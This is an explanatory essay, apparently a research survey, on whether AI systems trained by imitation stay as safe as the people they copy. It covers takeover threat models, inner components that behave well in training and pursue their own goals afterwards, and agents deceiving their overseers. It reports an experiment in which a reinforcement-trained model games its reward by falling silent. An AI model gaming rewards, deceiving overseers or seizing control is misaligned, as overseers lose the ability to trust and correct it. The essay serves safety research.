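The 40-step proof shows the opposite error. A model that gives each correct step a 60% probability would almost certainly fail all 1,000 attempts, so it would be judged to lack the ability. If reinforcement learning then raised each probability to 99%, the model would complete the proof 67% of the time. It would have learned every step by imitation, but it could almost never have finished the proof without the further training. Whether the further training added an ability or brought one out is partly a matter of definition.

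### The mathematical discoveries of 2026

In 2026, AI systems produced mathematical results that no person had found. One example is OpenAI's disproof of Paul Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, announced in May. Such results show that a system that begins by imitating people can later exceed what any of them has achieved. They are much weaker evidence about imitation alone, because the systems also learn in other ways.

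Companies publish few details about how they train their best mathematical models, so Zeng and colleagues look at two strong, publicly released systems, Goedel-Prover and DeepSeek's prover. Both depend on very large amounts of training data, much of it artificial, and the models now produce and supervise part of their own training. They write proofs in a formal language so that a computer can check each proof.

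The skill of human demonstrators does not cap this kind of training, because many of the demonstrations come from machines and the proof checker supplies a score that pure imitation never uses. A correct proof can enter the training data even if no human could have found it.

Zeng and colleagues also argue that success in mathematics competitions does not show that a model can go beyond the structures it learned in training, because the training problems resemble the test problems. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture is stronger evidence because no training text contained the answer, although the model built the disproof mostly from existing ideas.

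In a note about earlier AI work in mathematics, Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate the objection that the systems only apply human techniques more consistently, tenaciously or quickly. They reply that this is one of the ways in which students surpass their masters. That is a fair reply if the supposed limit is on the results an imitator can achieve, but it does not show that a system can acquire a technique that no human had.

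The Erdős result is also consistent with the argument about frozen models, because the proof relied on concepts that the model could have learned in training. The sceptics add that people did mathematics for centuries without a computer to check their proofs, so a system that needs one in training is not learning as people do. They would find it harder to explain a model that built a new theory while working, with no change to its weights, and then used it to solve problems that could not be solved with existing concepts.

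## Whether a better-than-human imitator stays as safe as the people it copies

In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, Christiano gives an argument for the safety of imitation that takes no technical knowledge to follow. A "copycat" system predicts what its user would do in a situation and then does it. Since people and machines have different bodies and senses, Christiano imagines the user operating the machine by remote control. The copycat "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it will not plot to take over the world unless its user would.

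Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply the argument to human extinction. No person has ever gained control over all of humanity, and very few people who did would let everyone die. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would be imitating people poorly, which an advanced imitator should not do. Reinforcement learning pushes a system to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. Cohen and Hutter consider that far more dangerous and want regulators to treat the two kinds of system differently.

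Even if the argument is right, a faithful copy of people might still do a lot of harm short of extinction, since people commit fraud and start wars.

### Human motives or human weakness

Matthew Barnett accepted the paper's conclusion but not its reasoning when commenting on Grilo's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2024), a forum post that shared an early version of the paper. He argued that nobody has gained total control over humanity because nobody has been able to, so the historical record is no evidence of what people would do if they had the chance.

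Vasco Grilo replied that few people would try, since someone who received $10 million would be unlikely to take big risks to turn it into $10 trillion. Grilo argued that a good imitator would share this lack of ambition. Barnett doubted this, and would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people wanted $10 trillion without the broad consent of others. They agreed that the vast majority of people would not want humanity to die out, though Barnett pointed out that nobody has observed a person with that much power.

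Barnett thinks imitators are probably safe, whatever their motives, because they will not have godlike powers. That reasoning assumes something like the demonstrator cap. If imitators can go far beyond the people they learn from, limited ability no longer keeps them safe. The case for safety then depends on how human motives would work in a position that no demonstrator has held.

### The robot that copies best by failing

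Christiano himself objects to the copycat because machines cannot copy people exactly, and the closest available copy may be a bad one. Suppose a person shows a robot how to stack blocks. The person succeeds in about 3 seconds in 95% of trials, and the pile collapses in the other 5%. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can make the pile collapse almost exactly as the person does.

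If imitation is measured by how often the robot does the same as the person, the best imitation is to fail every time. That matches the person in the 5% of trials where the person fails, whereas always stacking slowly never matches, because the person never takes 10 seconds.

The cross-entropy loss leads to the same result. Suppose the robot manages a quick stack once in 1,000 attempts. If it fails in all the others, its loss is

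−0.95 × log 0.001 − 0.05 × log 0.999 = 6.56

If it stacks the blocks slowly in half of the others, the loss rises to 6.60, because an action that the person never took does not lower the loss.

Michael Cohen answered this in a forum discussion, *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019). He argued that an imitator will still learn whatever human behavior it can, and that anyone who wants it simply to solve the task is wishing for a safe general AI. His answer is fair for imitators that can copy nearly everything, but a system that is weaker than people in some ways may be less safe than they are, even if it only does things that people sometimes do. For example, a surgical robot that could reproduce only a surgeon's failures would be dangerous.

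The example also shows that people may not want the copycat's guarantee, because it would rule out stacking the blocks slowly, which is the right thing for the robot to do. Christiano's fallback is to have the system maximize something such as a judge's rating of how well it carried out the intended behaviour. That brings back some of the risks that imitation was supposed to avoid.

### Whether an imitator might plan without human limits

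Krueger (2019) argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that because people plan, a good imitator of their decisions should learn something like their planning, but is unlikely to learn it exactly. People look only so far ahead and are satisfied at some point, and the imitator might learn to plan without these limits. Such a planner could seek power as a step towards almost any goal.

Krueger added in the forum discussion that superhuman planning is presumably simpler to describe than human planning. In Cohen and Hutter's version of the argument, achieving X in the best possible way is often a simpler idea than achieving X as a human would, and learners tend to favour simple explanations of their data.

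They reply that the data rule this explanation out. A planner without limits would try to take control of the world to ensure it achieved X, and nobody in the data behaves that way. People may act optimally in a few settings, but the learner has to explain all the data, and a theory in which people plan perfectly in those settings and with human limits everywhere else is more complicated than one without the exceptions.

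Data can quickly outweigh simplicity. Suppose describing the unlimited planner takes 20 fewer bits than describing the human-like planner, so an ideal learner initially considers it about a million times more likely (2²⁰). If the unlimited planner gives each recorded action half the probability that the human-like planner does, 20 recorded actions cancel this advantage. After 100 recorded actions, the learner considers the human-like planner 2⁸⁰ times more likely.

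This argument works only if the records distinguish a human-like planner from a dangerous one. A planner that behaves exactly like a person until it has a safe opportunity to seize power fits the data just as well as a human-like one, because no record shows anybody with such an opportunity. Cohen and Hutter can still say that the exception makes this planner more complicated. That seems right, but their argument then depends on the learner's bias toward simplicity rather than on the data, so Barnett's objection applies here too.

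Krueger called Cohen's reply "a very good argument" but was unsure how decisive it was. A neural network might suddenly learn to plan and learn the human limits only later, which would leave a dangerous period during training. This would matter mainly if the half-trained system could affect the world. In ordinary imitation training, it only produces predictions to be compared with the records.

Cohen and Hutter also reject five other arguments that imitators could be dangerous:

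- Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that accurate prediction requires choices about what to think about, and that whatever part of the system makes them might seize control of the world to improve its predictions.
- Christiano suggested in 2016 that a predictor might come to believe that intelligent beings elsewhere were broadcasting its data, and then reproduce harmful "mistakes" that they had inserted.
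- Gwern Branwen imagined in 2022 that an imitator might take itself for a character in a story about a superintelligent AI and continue the story by taking over.
- Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a system able to simulate human planning contains a planner, which might pursue ends of its own.
- Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019 how a component with its own goals might behave well during training, so that training would not change it, and pursue those goals afterwards.

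Several of the replies also rely on simplicity. A component that helps with prediction only has to model the computation it belongs to. Beliefs about the computer it runs on, or about what happens after training, would add complexity without improving its predictions. This reply seems weaker for language models, because their training text includes many descriptions of how developers train and use language models. Cohen and Hutter also argue that training would gradually remove a component that did nothing except approve a good imitation, but they concede that this depends on the network's design and is not conclusive.

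They reply to Branwen that people who write about an AI takeover do not know how to carry one out, so a copy of such a writer would not know either. This is convincing for an exact copy. An imitator that combined the knowledge of many specialists could in principle devise a more workable plan, although the most likely next sentence in a novel is still one a novelist would write.

### A limit on how much harm can grow

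The proof of the demonstrator cap applies to any quantity that depends on actions, including harm. Under its assumptions, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 therefore causes as much harm on average as its demonstrators do. An imitator that scores above their average must behave differently from them, so the proof no longer guarantees that its average harm equals theirs.

Jessica Taylor proposed a weaker one in 2016, which Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, restates and extends. Let p(a) be the probability that a person takes action a, and π(a) the probability that the system does. Suppose that no action is more than 1/q times likelier for the system than for people, where q is between 0 and 1. If h(a) is the harm that action a does, and is never negative, then

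Σ π(a) × h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a) × h(a)

because each term on the left is at most 1/q times the matching term on the right. The system's expected harm is at most 1/q times what people would cause. This is true even of kinds of harm that nobody has thought of.

Suppose 60% of people take the most common action in some situation. An imitator near temperature 0 always takes it, so the action is 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67 times as likely as it is among people. Expected harm from that one step is therefore at most 1.67 times as high.

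Over a long task, the factors multiply. If people take the most common step 60% of the time at each of 100 steps, the probability that a person takes all 100 is

0.6¹⁰⁰ ≈ 6.5 × 10⁻²³

or about 6 in 10²³. The imitator takes all 100 steps every time. The factor is now about 1.5 × 10²², which makes the bound useless. If one human run in a billion ended in disaster, the bound would allow every one of the imitator's runs to end that way, and it would do so from the 41st step onwards.

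The limit on the growth of harm depends heavily on how far people agree:

| Share of people who take the most common step | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.01 | 1.11 | 2.73 |
| 90% | 1.11 | 2.87 | about 38,000 |
| 60% | 1.67 | 165 | 1.5 × 10²² |

A low temperature therefore still allows a meaningful guarantee in routine work, where people nearly always do the same thing, but not in long tasks with many judgment calls.

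A series of actions can be extreme even if each one is ordinary. Suppose the traders at a large fund sell a block of shares in 60% of hours and buy one in the other 40%. Over 100 hours, they sell about 20 more blocks than they buy. An imitator near temperature 0 picks the most common action every hour, so it sells 100 blocks and could crash the price. A person who had sold 50 times in a row might stop to reconsider, but the data are unlikely to include anyone who had done that.

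If each step did separate harm, and the imitator met the same situations as people, total harm would grow by a factor of only 1.67, however long the task. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends Taylor's method to tasks with many steps by assuming that the harm from each step is independent. The share sales break that assumption, because the hundredth sale may do much more damage than the first.

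The bound describes the worst case, in which all the harm lies on the runs that the imitator makes more likely. Lowering the temperature does not select runs for their harm. Where most harm comes from slips, as in driving and flying, lowering it should make the imitator safer than its demonstrators. People agree with Maia's chess moves about 53% of the time, so a person would play all 40 of its moves in a game about once in 100 billion games, but the only effect of this difference is that Maia plays better chess.

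### Choosing among whole runs

Taylor proposes a system called a quantilizer. It ranks actions people might take by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, with each action weighted by how likely people are to take it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the research institute where Taylor worked, reports that choosing from the top 10% raises expected cost at most tenfold, and choosing from the top 1% at most a hundredfold. But it warns that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

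Carey handles multi-step tasks by treating a whole policy as a single action. A simple version would generate 1,000 complete runs at temperature 1 and carry out one of the best 100, picked at random. Expected harm per run would then rise about tenfold at most, however many steps a run had. This method needs at least an estimate of the score, so it is no longer pure imitation.

The same bound limits success. If people succeed in a share s of their runs, a system within the bound succeeds in at most s/q of its own. When people succeed half the time, a factor (1/q) of 2 is enough to allow a system that always succeeds. But if people complete a proof once in 750 million attempts, a system that always completes it needs a factor of at least 750 million. A system can therefore be moderately better than people and keep a useful guarantee of this kind, but not if it regularly does what people almost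 never manage.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks where the system's score differed from the true aim. In one, a car had to get over a hill to a finish line, but the score rewarded it for being far to the right. To build the quantilizers, Carey ranked human runs by the flawed score and trained imitators on the top ones. Agents trained by reinforcement learning got high flawed scores but did badly on the true aim in all three tasks, and the quantilizers beat them. The strictest quantilizer, which copied the top 1% of runs, did much better than plain imitation in a hopping-robot task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation in the other two.

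The bound is also limited to harm that the system adds, so it doesn't cover benefits that the system removes. Suppose a few nurses double-check every dose and occasionally save a life. A system that drops this habit has not made any harmful action much more likely, but patients lose a benefit that was not included in any score. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be both arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad, only an exact copy of the demonstrators' behaviour has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* argues that this assumption is realistic for a fully general, autonomous system, whose actions could do enormous good or harm.

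### What a vote does to values

An imitator near temperature 0 takes a vote on how to behave as well as on what is true. Invented figures for three kinds of behaviour show the effect:

| Behaviour | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping somebody plan a murder | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0% |
| Stopping work to report a doubtful result | 5% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Rejecting a tenant because of a foreign name | 55% | 60% | 100% |

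The first row is the best case for voting. Geoffrey Miller objected to Cohen and Hutter's argument on the grounds that some people want mass death, such as terrorists who call for the killing of all unbelievers. Grilo replied that such groups will not be training the most powerful models, which will go on imitating most people. Lowering the temperature strengthens this reply. At temperature 1, a system that received a million requests for help with a murder would agree to about 1,000 of them, but near temperature 0 it would agree to none.

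But an imitator follows the majority only among the people who write in a given context, and most contributors to an extremist forum are extremists. An imitator that continues one of their discussions near temperature 0 may be more consistently extreme than they are, for the same reason that it answers legal questions as lawyers do.

Sampling an imitator at low temperature removes rare caution along with rare malice, because both depart from what most people do. This can matter a great deal where safety depends on a few people who object. If ten people review a plan and each has an independent 5% chance of stopping it, somebody stops it about 40% of the time. Ten copies of an imitator near temperature 0 would almost never stop it. At temperature 1, ten independently sampled copies would stop it as often as the people do.

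The third row resembles a shared misconception, except that the error is moral rather than factual. If 55% of landlords reject tenants for having a foreign name, a tenant with such a name who applies to ten landlords still has a 99.7% chance of finding at least one who doesn't. If all ten use the same imitator near temperature 0, all ten reject the tenant. The demonstrators are no more prejudiced than before, but the tenant can no longer get around the prejudice by finding an exception.

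A developer could train the system on people with better judgment than most. That would change the majority view among the people it copies, but the imitator would still drop every minority view, including any that were right.

A vote at each step may not even produce what the majority would do. Suppose 60 of 100 doctors think a treatment would help, and 36 of those 60 also think the patient has properly consented. Only these 36 would go ahead. An imitator that writes out its reasoning near temperature 0 takes the majority view at each step, first that the treatment would help and then that the patient has consented. It goes ahead every time, although 64 of the 100 doctors would not.

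### Acts that no demonstrator ever judged

Skill selection weakens the safety case less than voting does. At temperature 1, a perfect imitator's individual answers about contract law do the same amount of harm as answers from the people who write about it.

Combining knowledge is different, because people restrain themselves partly by judging what they are about to do, and an imitator can combine facts that no one person had to make a judgment about. Suppose one neighbour writes online that the owners of a house on Mill Lane are away every August, and another writes that its back door doesn't lock. Neither had to decide whether to give a burglar both facts. An imitator that combines them could tell a burglar when the house is empty and how to get in, and its data contain no example of someone who knew both facts and refused to share them.

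The imitator might refuse anyway, by generalising from the many other cases in which people don't help burglars. Its safety would then depend on how well it generalises, which copying does not guarantee. Taylor's bound does not help, because no finite factor covers an action that people never take. Carey states as a theorem that if a system sometimes does what no demonstrator does, there is no limit to how bad the outcome could be.

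New acts can also be harmless or useful, as OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's conjecture was. Human behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish these from harmful new acts, because people haven't done either kind. An agent that pursues an inferred goal has the same problem, since an error in the goal can lead it to actions that nobody has taken.

#### Situations that the demonstrators never met

An imitator can face this difficulty without combining anything, just because something new happens. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a careful imitator cannot rule out every action a person would refuse in a new situation, so it has to give such actions some probability. On its own, the imitator would seldom take them, but a system that optimizes a score can select for them.

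This undermines the quantilizer's bound, which requires the true human probabilities. Suppose people would never take some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.1% because it can't rule the action out. A quantilizer that chooses from the top 1% of the imitator's actions may take it 10% of the time, even though the bound allows at most a hundred times the human rate, which is zero.

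Chatbot developers face a similar problem when they improve an imitator by reinforcement learning, commonly with a penalty for departing from the original. The penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the runs of the improved system, of

log( probability of the run under the improved system ÷ its probability under the imitator )

For the 100 steps at 60% each, the divergence is 100 × log(1/0.6), or about 51.

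Cohen and colleagues prove that, for an ideal learner, a low divergence gives little protection once something unprecedented happens. Some policy then achieves almost the highest possible reward with only a small increase in divergence. The size of this increase depends mainly on how many bits it takes to describe the reward and the new event, and not on how safe the demonstrators were. More human data help only by making simple new events rarer, which happens extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

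Researchers tested part of this argument with Mixtral, a language model trained to predict text. One copy played a student and another played a teacher. They used reinforcement learning to reward the teacher when the student's replies sounded positive, and limited the teacher's total divergence from the original model to 10 in some runs and 20 in others.

With a limit of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half of the maximum reward every time. The original model assigned a low probability to falling silent, so doing so used up much of the limit. Once the silence had begun, the original model assigned a high probability to more silence, so continuing it used up almost none of what was left. With a limit of 10, the teacher did the same thing less reliably. When another language model compared the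 teachers, it rated the original better than the limit-20 teacher in 89% of comparisons and better than the limit-10 teacher in 85%.

A divergence of 10 corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". The system had apparently stayed close to the imitator while moving much further from people. Longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence contained at least as large a share of silence, so the researchers advise developers to watch total divergence, not divergence per word.

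The silent teacher was unhelpful but not catastrophic, and the experiment did not test the claim that policies with nearly the highest reward are usually simple. The experiment also used a system trained by reinforcement learning, whereas a pure imitator at temperature 1 would take the improbable actions only as often as it predicted them.

Even a perfect prediction of human behaviour might not be safe in a new situation. Participants in the forum discussion with Krueger worried that people themselves are not safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. In the same discussion, Cohen proposed running very many imitations much faster than any person thinks, which would itself be an unusual circumstance.

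#### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues favour an imitator that stops when it is unsure. It keeps several plausible theories of how the demonstrator behaves and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. For a driver at a junction, it might have two theories:

| | Straight on | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First theory | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Second theory | 50% | 30% | 20% |
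| Imitator | 50% | 30% | 0% |

The imitator's probabilities for its possible actions add up to 80%, and it asks a person what to do the other 20% of the time. If one of the theories is correct, the imitator never takes an action more often than the demonstrator would. The limit on divergence then works as intended, because a system that stays close to this imitator stays at least as close to the demonstrator.

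The imitator queries a person less often as it learns. The sum of the cubes of its query probabilities is finite, so the probability can exceed any fixed level, such as 1%, only a finite number of times. A person still has to be available to answer each query.

Cohen and colleagues expect this approach to allow an imitator to perform somewhat better than humans, but not as well as possible. They could not test it because they knew of no practical way to compute such an imitator for a large model. As a possible first step, they suggest training several imitators and comparing their predictions, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a mistake could be catastrophic.

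## Whether imitation-based agents can match outcome-trained agents

A safe imitator reduces the danger from AI only if people use it in place of riskier systems. Developers will be tempted to choose an outcome-trained agent if it earns more money or solves more problems. AI safety researchers call what developers give up by choosing the safer system the alignment tax. In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a safe method might be worth pursuing if it ran about 20 times slower than its competitors, but not if it ran a million times slower. Paul Christiano thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be too much.

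### One imitator and many copies

An imitator that is no better than one person can still do far more work than one person, because software can run in many copies and faster than people think. Extra copies help only with work that can be divided. If a share p of a project can be split among n copies and the rest has to be done in order, the copies finish it faster than one would by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/n)

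When 90% of a project can be split up, a thousand copies finish it 9.9 times as fast as one, and a million copies only 10 times as fast. Running every copy at ten times human speed makes the whole project ten times faster again, including the part that can't be split.

The demonstrator cap doesn't rule this out, because it compares an imitator with people working under the same conditions. But a thousand copies are less varied than a thousand people, because they all share one imitator's misconceptions. A vote among them therefore removes only the imitator's random errors.

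### Taking the action a person would approve

Christiano proposed several ways to get more out of a human's judgment than the human could deliver alone. One is the approval-directed agent, which estimates how its human overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length. The agent then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

If Arthur plays chess, it makes the move that Hugh would judge best, even if another move would win faster. Since an action has to look good to both of them, the less able of the two limits the quality of Arthur's decisions. Arthur can still do better than Hugh usually does, because Hugh doesn't have time to think at length about every action. Arthur may also find actions that Hugh would approve of but would never have thought of.

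Arthur's choice can depend on how Hugh rates the actions. Suppose Arthur can cross a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing or take a slightly longer road, and Arthur believes that Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh rates a safe crossing 1, the detour 0.999 and a collapse 0, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99 but the detour has 0.999, so Arthur takes the detour.

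In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), Steven Byrnes follows an argument by Abram Demski to explain how the proposal is meant to prevent Arthur from manipulating Hugh. An agent that tries to get Hugh to rate it highly after it has acted could do so by deceiving him. An approval-directed agent instead judges a plan by what the present Hugh thinks of it, and he would give a low rating to a plan to deceive him.

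Christiano also expects mistakes to do less damage than they would in an agent with a goal. If Hugh is bored and rates carelessly, Arthur acts carelessly, but it doesn't pursue a mistaken goal with all its ability.

In an essay on Arbital, Christiano groups approval-directed agents with imitators and with systems that learn what a person wants in a narrow task. He argues that all three share research problems, especially how to keep people well enough informed to guide them. Yudkowsky objects that a system that predicts people might model them as doing and approving whatever maximizes some quantity, and might then kill its users in pursuit of it. This resembles Krueger's worry about imitators that learn to plan without human limits.

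### Imitating a person who has AI help

Another of Christiano's proposals keeps imitation but improves the demonstrator. It trains a system to give the answers that a person would give with the help of the previous system. Giving the person this help is called amplification, and training one system to reproduce the resulting answers is called distillation. Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) repeats the two steps.

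Suppose a person has ten seconds per question, just long enough to say which of two long numbers is larger. The task is to find the largest number in a longer list.

1. The developers record the person's answers for many pairs of numbers and train an imitator on them.
2. They give the person lists of four numbers and two copies of the imitator. The person sends one pair to each copy and compares the two numbers that come back.
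3. They train a new imitator to go straight from the four numbers to the person's final answer.
4. They give the person lists of eight numbers and two copies of the new imitator, and so on.

The length of list that an imitator can handle doubles each time. Without help, the person has time to look at only two numbers and picks the larger, which is the largest in a list of eight 25% of the time:

| Imitator | Length of list | Person alone is right |
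|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 100% |
| Second | 4 | 50% |
| Third | 8 | 25% |
| Tenth | 1,024 | 0.2% |

If every copy is perfect, the tenth imitator is always right, even though none of the systems received feedback on whether an answer was correct. Within each round, the imitator is still only as good as the person with helpers, and the improvement comes from the amplification between rounds.

Errors can build up over successive comparisons. If each comparison is right 99% of the time, a ten-round knockout among 1,024 numbers finds the largest about 90% of the time. Sampling at a low temperature can remove random errors before they reach the next round, but not consistent ones.

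The person could also find the largest of 1,024 numbers alone, given a few hours. Christiano accepts that amplification can't do better than a person who thinks for as long as they like, but he expects that people would reach good answers to the questions that matter if they thought for long enough. So amplification greatly raises the limit, from what a person does in ten seconds to what that person could eventually work out.

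### Copying the answers or rating them

Amplification can use approval instead of imitation. In this version, the new system proposes answers, the person rates them with the helpers' assistance, and reinforcement learning makes highly rated answers more likely. Christiano and some of his collaborators came to favour this approach.

The main argument for imitation is that its endpoint is known. If training worked perfectly, the system would behave like a person who can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. One can at least reason about how an enormous group of people would behave. Perfect training on approval would instead produce a group of people mixed with systems that have searched for the answers those people rate highest, which may be good or merely persuasive.

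The risk of finding an answer that fools the judge depends heavily on how many answers are tried. Suppose one possible answer in a million is worthless but misleads the judge into giving it top marks. A person who thinks of ten answers has a 0.001% chance of finding one. A training process that tries ten million is almost certain to find one, and will then make the agent more likely to give that answer.

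Imitation also benefits from every general advance in language models, since it uses the same kind of training. But the person with helpers eventually becomes too capable for the new system to copy. The closest copy it can produce may then be a poor one, as with the robot that matched a block-stacker best by failing. A system trained on approval is free to solve the problem in any way it can, and judging an answer is often easier than producing it.

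One suggested remedy is for the person with helpers to simplify their answers until the new system can follow them, as a teacher does for a child. Another, from Christiano, is to train on approval while penalizing departures from an attempted imitation. He also argues that avoiding approval training does not prevent misleading answers, because searching many options for the best-rated one is so useful that even a system that learned everything by imitation would have to do it at some point to be competitive. Defenders of imitation reply that a person who sets up such a search can adapt it to the case, for example by limiting the number of options, whereas a training process searches blindly.

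In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano suggests that approval suits weak systems, which are unlikely to fool the user, and imitation suits systems powerful enough to copy people. But a real system is likely to be very powerful in some respects and worse than people in others.

Approval also has a limit, though using it only where imitation fails seems sensible. Christiano gives the example of an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and defends it with physics that nobody can follow. People can either reject the design and lose whatever it offered, or build it and judge by the results, which amounts to training on outcomes.

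### Whether good intentions carry over to a large assembly

Yudkowsky set out his objections to amplification in 2018, and Christiano answered them point by point. Yudkowsky's main objection was that a system made of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning. He adapted the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone who speaks only English follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters. The room produces good Chinese, but the person inside doesn't understand it and couldn't use the room to say something of their own.

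Suppose a thousand clerks each multiply two numbers every ten seconds and pass the results on. In about four months, they could do a billion multiplications, enough to run a small neural network once. If that network designs poisons, the clerks have together designed a poison, even if every one of them would have refused had they known what the numbers were for.

Yudkowsky argued that amplification would have to work this way to be powerful. He imagined a system of people who each work for one day, starting with knowledge of only arithmetic and able to learn algebra by evening. Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks, depends on calculus. He argued that these people could invent it only by carrying out steps of a program that none of them understood, and that their good intentions would then have no influence on what the program did.

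Christiano replied that harmful behaviour comes from particular kinds of optimization, such as a search for whatever gets a high rating, and that he had never argued that a system of good parts is good. His plan is to build weak agents that don't optimize in these ways, combine them in ways that don't introduce such optimization, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning agents could still end up running a harmful optimizer, and that the plan would then have failed. He thought the disagreement was over whether difficult thinking can be broken into parts that modest thinkers understand, and he hoped to settle it by experiments on simple tasks.

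The reply answers the charge of a logical mistake but does not solve the practical problem. One could instruct the people in the system never to run a program they don't understand. That would stop the clerks, but it might also keep the system from doing its most advanced work. Critics point out that a group told to answer only simple arithmetic questions would be perfectly safe, so calling a group safe means little unless one also specifies what it can do.

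#### How exact the copies have to be

Yudkowsky said he remained excited about Christiano's ideas because an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would have no hidden behavior. Testing a program's results can show that it solves a Rubik's Cube, but can't easily show that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending signals to a mobile phone.

But he also argued that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. It would be easier to build a program that beats Shusaku, a great nineteenth-century Go player, than one whose games a scholar couldn't tell from Shusaku's. A system able to imitate people exactly would therefore already be powerful enough to be dangerous, and developers would need some other way to trust it. If the copies are inexact, the guarantee weakens, and each round of amplification copies a system that is itself made of copies.

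Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said that his approach didn't depend on it. He proposed to have a more capable overseer examine how each new system reaches its decisions, and to search in advance for situations in which it might behave badly. He acknowledged that both are hard problems and said that he would largely give up hope for his approach if either proved impossible. If the copies are imperfect, then, the safety of amplification depends more on these inspection methods than on imitation itself.

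### Where current systems get their competence

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) argues that current language models produce a given step of a working plan mostly because a person would have written the same thing in similar circumstances. He thinks the models seem basically nice because they pick up human habits and wishes along with human skills. He expects future systems to act because a plan leads to reward, and such a system would have no reason to be kind unless somebody found a way to reward real kindness.

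He illustrates the present balance with the chance that a model writes a correct answer to a difficult mathematical problem. The percentages are his own guesses, which he calls "somewhat-made-up", and not measurements. The last column is the base-2 logarithm of the improvement at each stage:

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10⁻⁵⁰ | – |
| After learning to predict text | 0.1% | 156 |
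| After training on human or AI ratings | 1% | 3.3 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 30% | 4.9 |

Imitation supplies 95% of the bits in this example, slightly less than Byrnes's overall estimate of 99%. But the later training multiplies the success rate by 300, and the success rate matters more to someone who needs a proof. Whether most of a model's ability comes from imitation therefore depends heavily on the measure.

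Byrnes adds that training on ratings uses far less computation than learning to predict text. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems uses more, but he believes most of that computation goes into generating attempts and relatively little into changing the model. He expects the balance to shift if developers scale up this reinforcement learning, and warns that it selects for success by any means, including cheating. On this view, developers who train harder on outcomes to gain competence lose some of the good behaviour that came from human text.

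He also doubts that weaker AIs could supervise stronger ones, as amplification by approval requires. Suppose an AI has spent six months planning a company. Each decision builds on what it has learned, so a supervisor checking even one decision in a thousand would first have to learn nearly everything the AI knows. Good records would reduce this work, but the supervisor would still need to understand them.

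In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes rejects amplification but still thinks approval might work. He compares approval-directed agents to people who take pride in their honesty. Someone who admires an honest friend would like that friend's approval but would be repelled by the thought of winning it through a trick. If human brains can work this way, a capable AI might too.

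He doesn't know whether this leads to a workable plan, and he names two obstacles. The AI would consult a learned model of its supervisor, which could differ from the real supervisor. It would also be limited by what the supervisor knows. An AI working on advanced nanotechnology might consider experiments that the supervisor can't approve or reject because their descriptions mean nothing to him. A commenter proposed rewarding the AI for explanations that the simulated supervisor can understand. That would help when an idea can be built up from familiar ones, but teaching the supervisor takes time that a competitor wouldn't have to spend.

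### Imitating people over months and years

Cole Wyeth, working with Demski, made a more hopeful proposal in 2025. It starts with a trustworthy person and a slightly smarter AI adviser. The person follows strict rules about which advice to use, designed so that the advice can't be expected to do harm. The developers record what the two do together, train an imitator on the record, and give that imitator a still smarter adviser. The added ability comes from advisers trained by other means, rather than from copies working together as in IDA.

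Wyeth gives an example of a safe rule. Suppose someone can take $6 or draw one of ten numbers at random. A winning number pays $10. Each number has an even chance of winning, but finding out which ones win takes more computation than the person can do. Without advice, the draw is worth $5. If the adviser proves that seven of the numbers win, the draw is worth at least $7, so the person should draw.

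If the adviser proves only that five win, it may be hiding that the others lose. The draw could then be worth as little as $5, so the person should take the $6. But if the other five are too hard even for the adviser to work out, it can't hide anything about them. Each still has an even chance of winning, so the draw is worth 5 + 2.5 = $7.50.

The proposal relies on Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitation is probably safe, and on the assumption that imitators stay faithful to a person for a long time. Byrnes objected to the second assumption. Like other sceptics about models with frozen weights, he doubts that an imitator can keep learning as a person does, so every round of copying would be a "giant and unrecoverable step backwards" in ability.

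He proposed a test with AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing against itself. Developers would train it to a rating of 2500 and then train an imitator on the whole history of its improvement. Byrnes was sure that the imitator, with its weights fixed, could not keep improving to 3500. Wyeth agreed about existing systems, but expected a future imitator to reach 3500 if it could play about as many practice games as AlphaZero would have needed.

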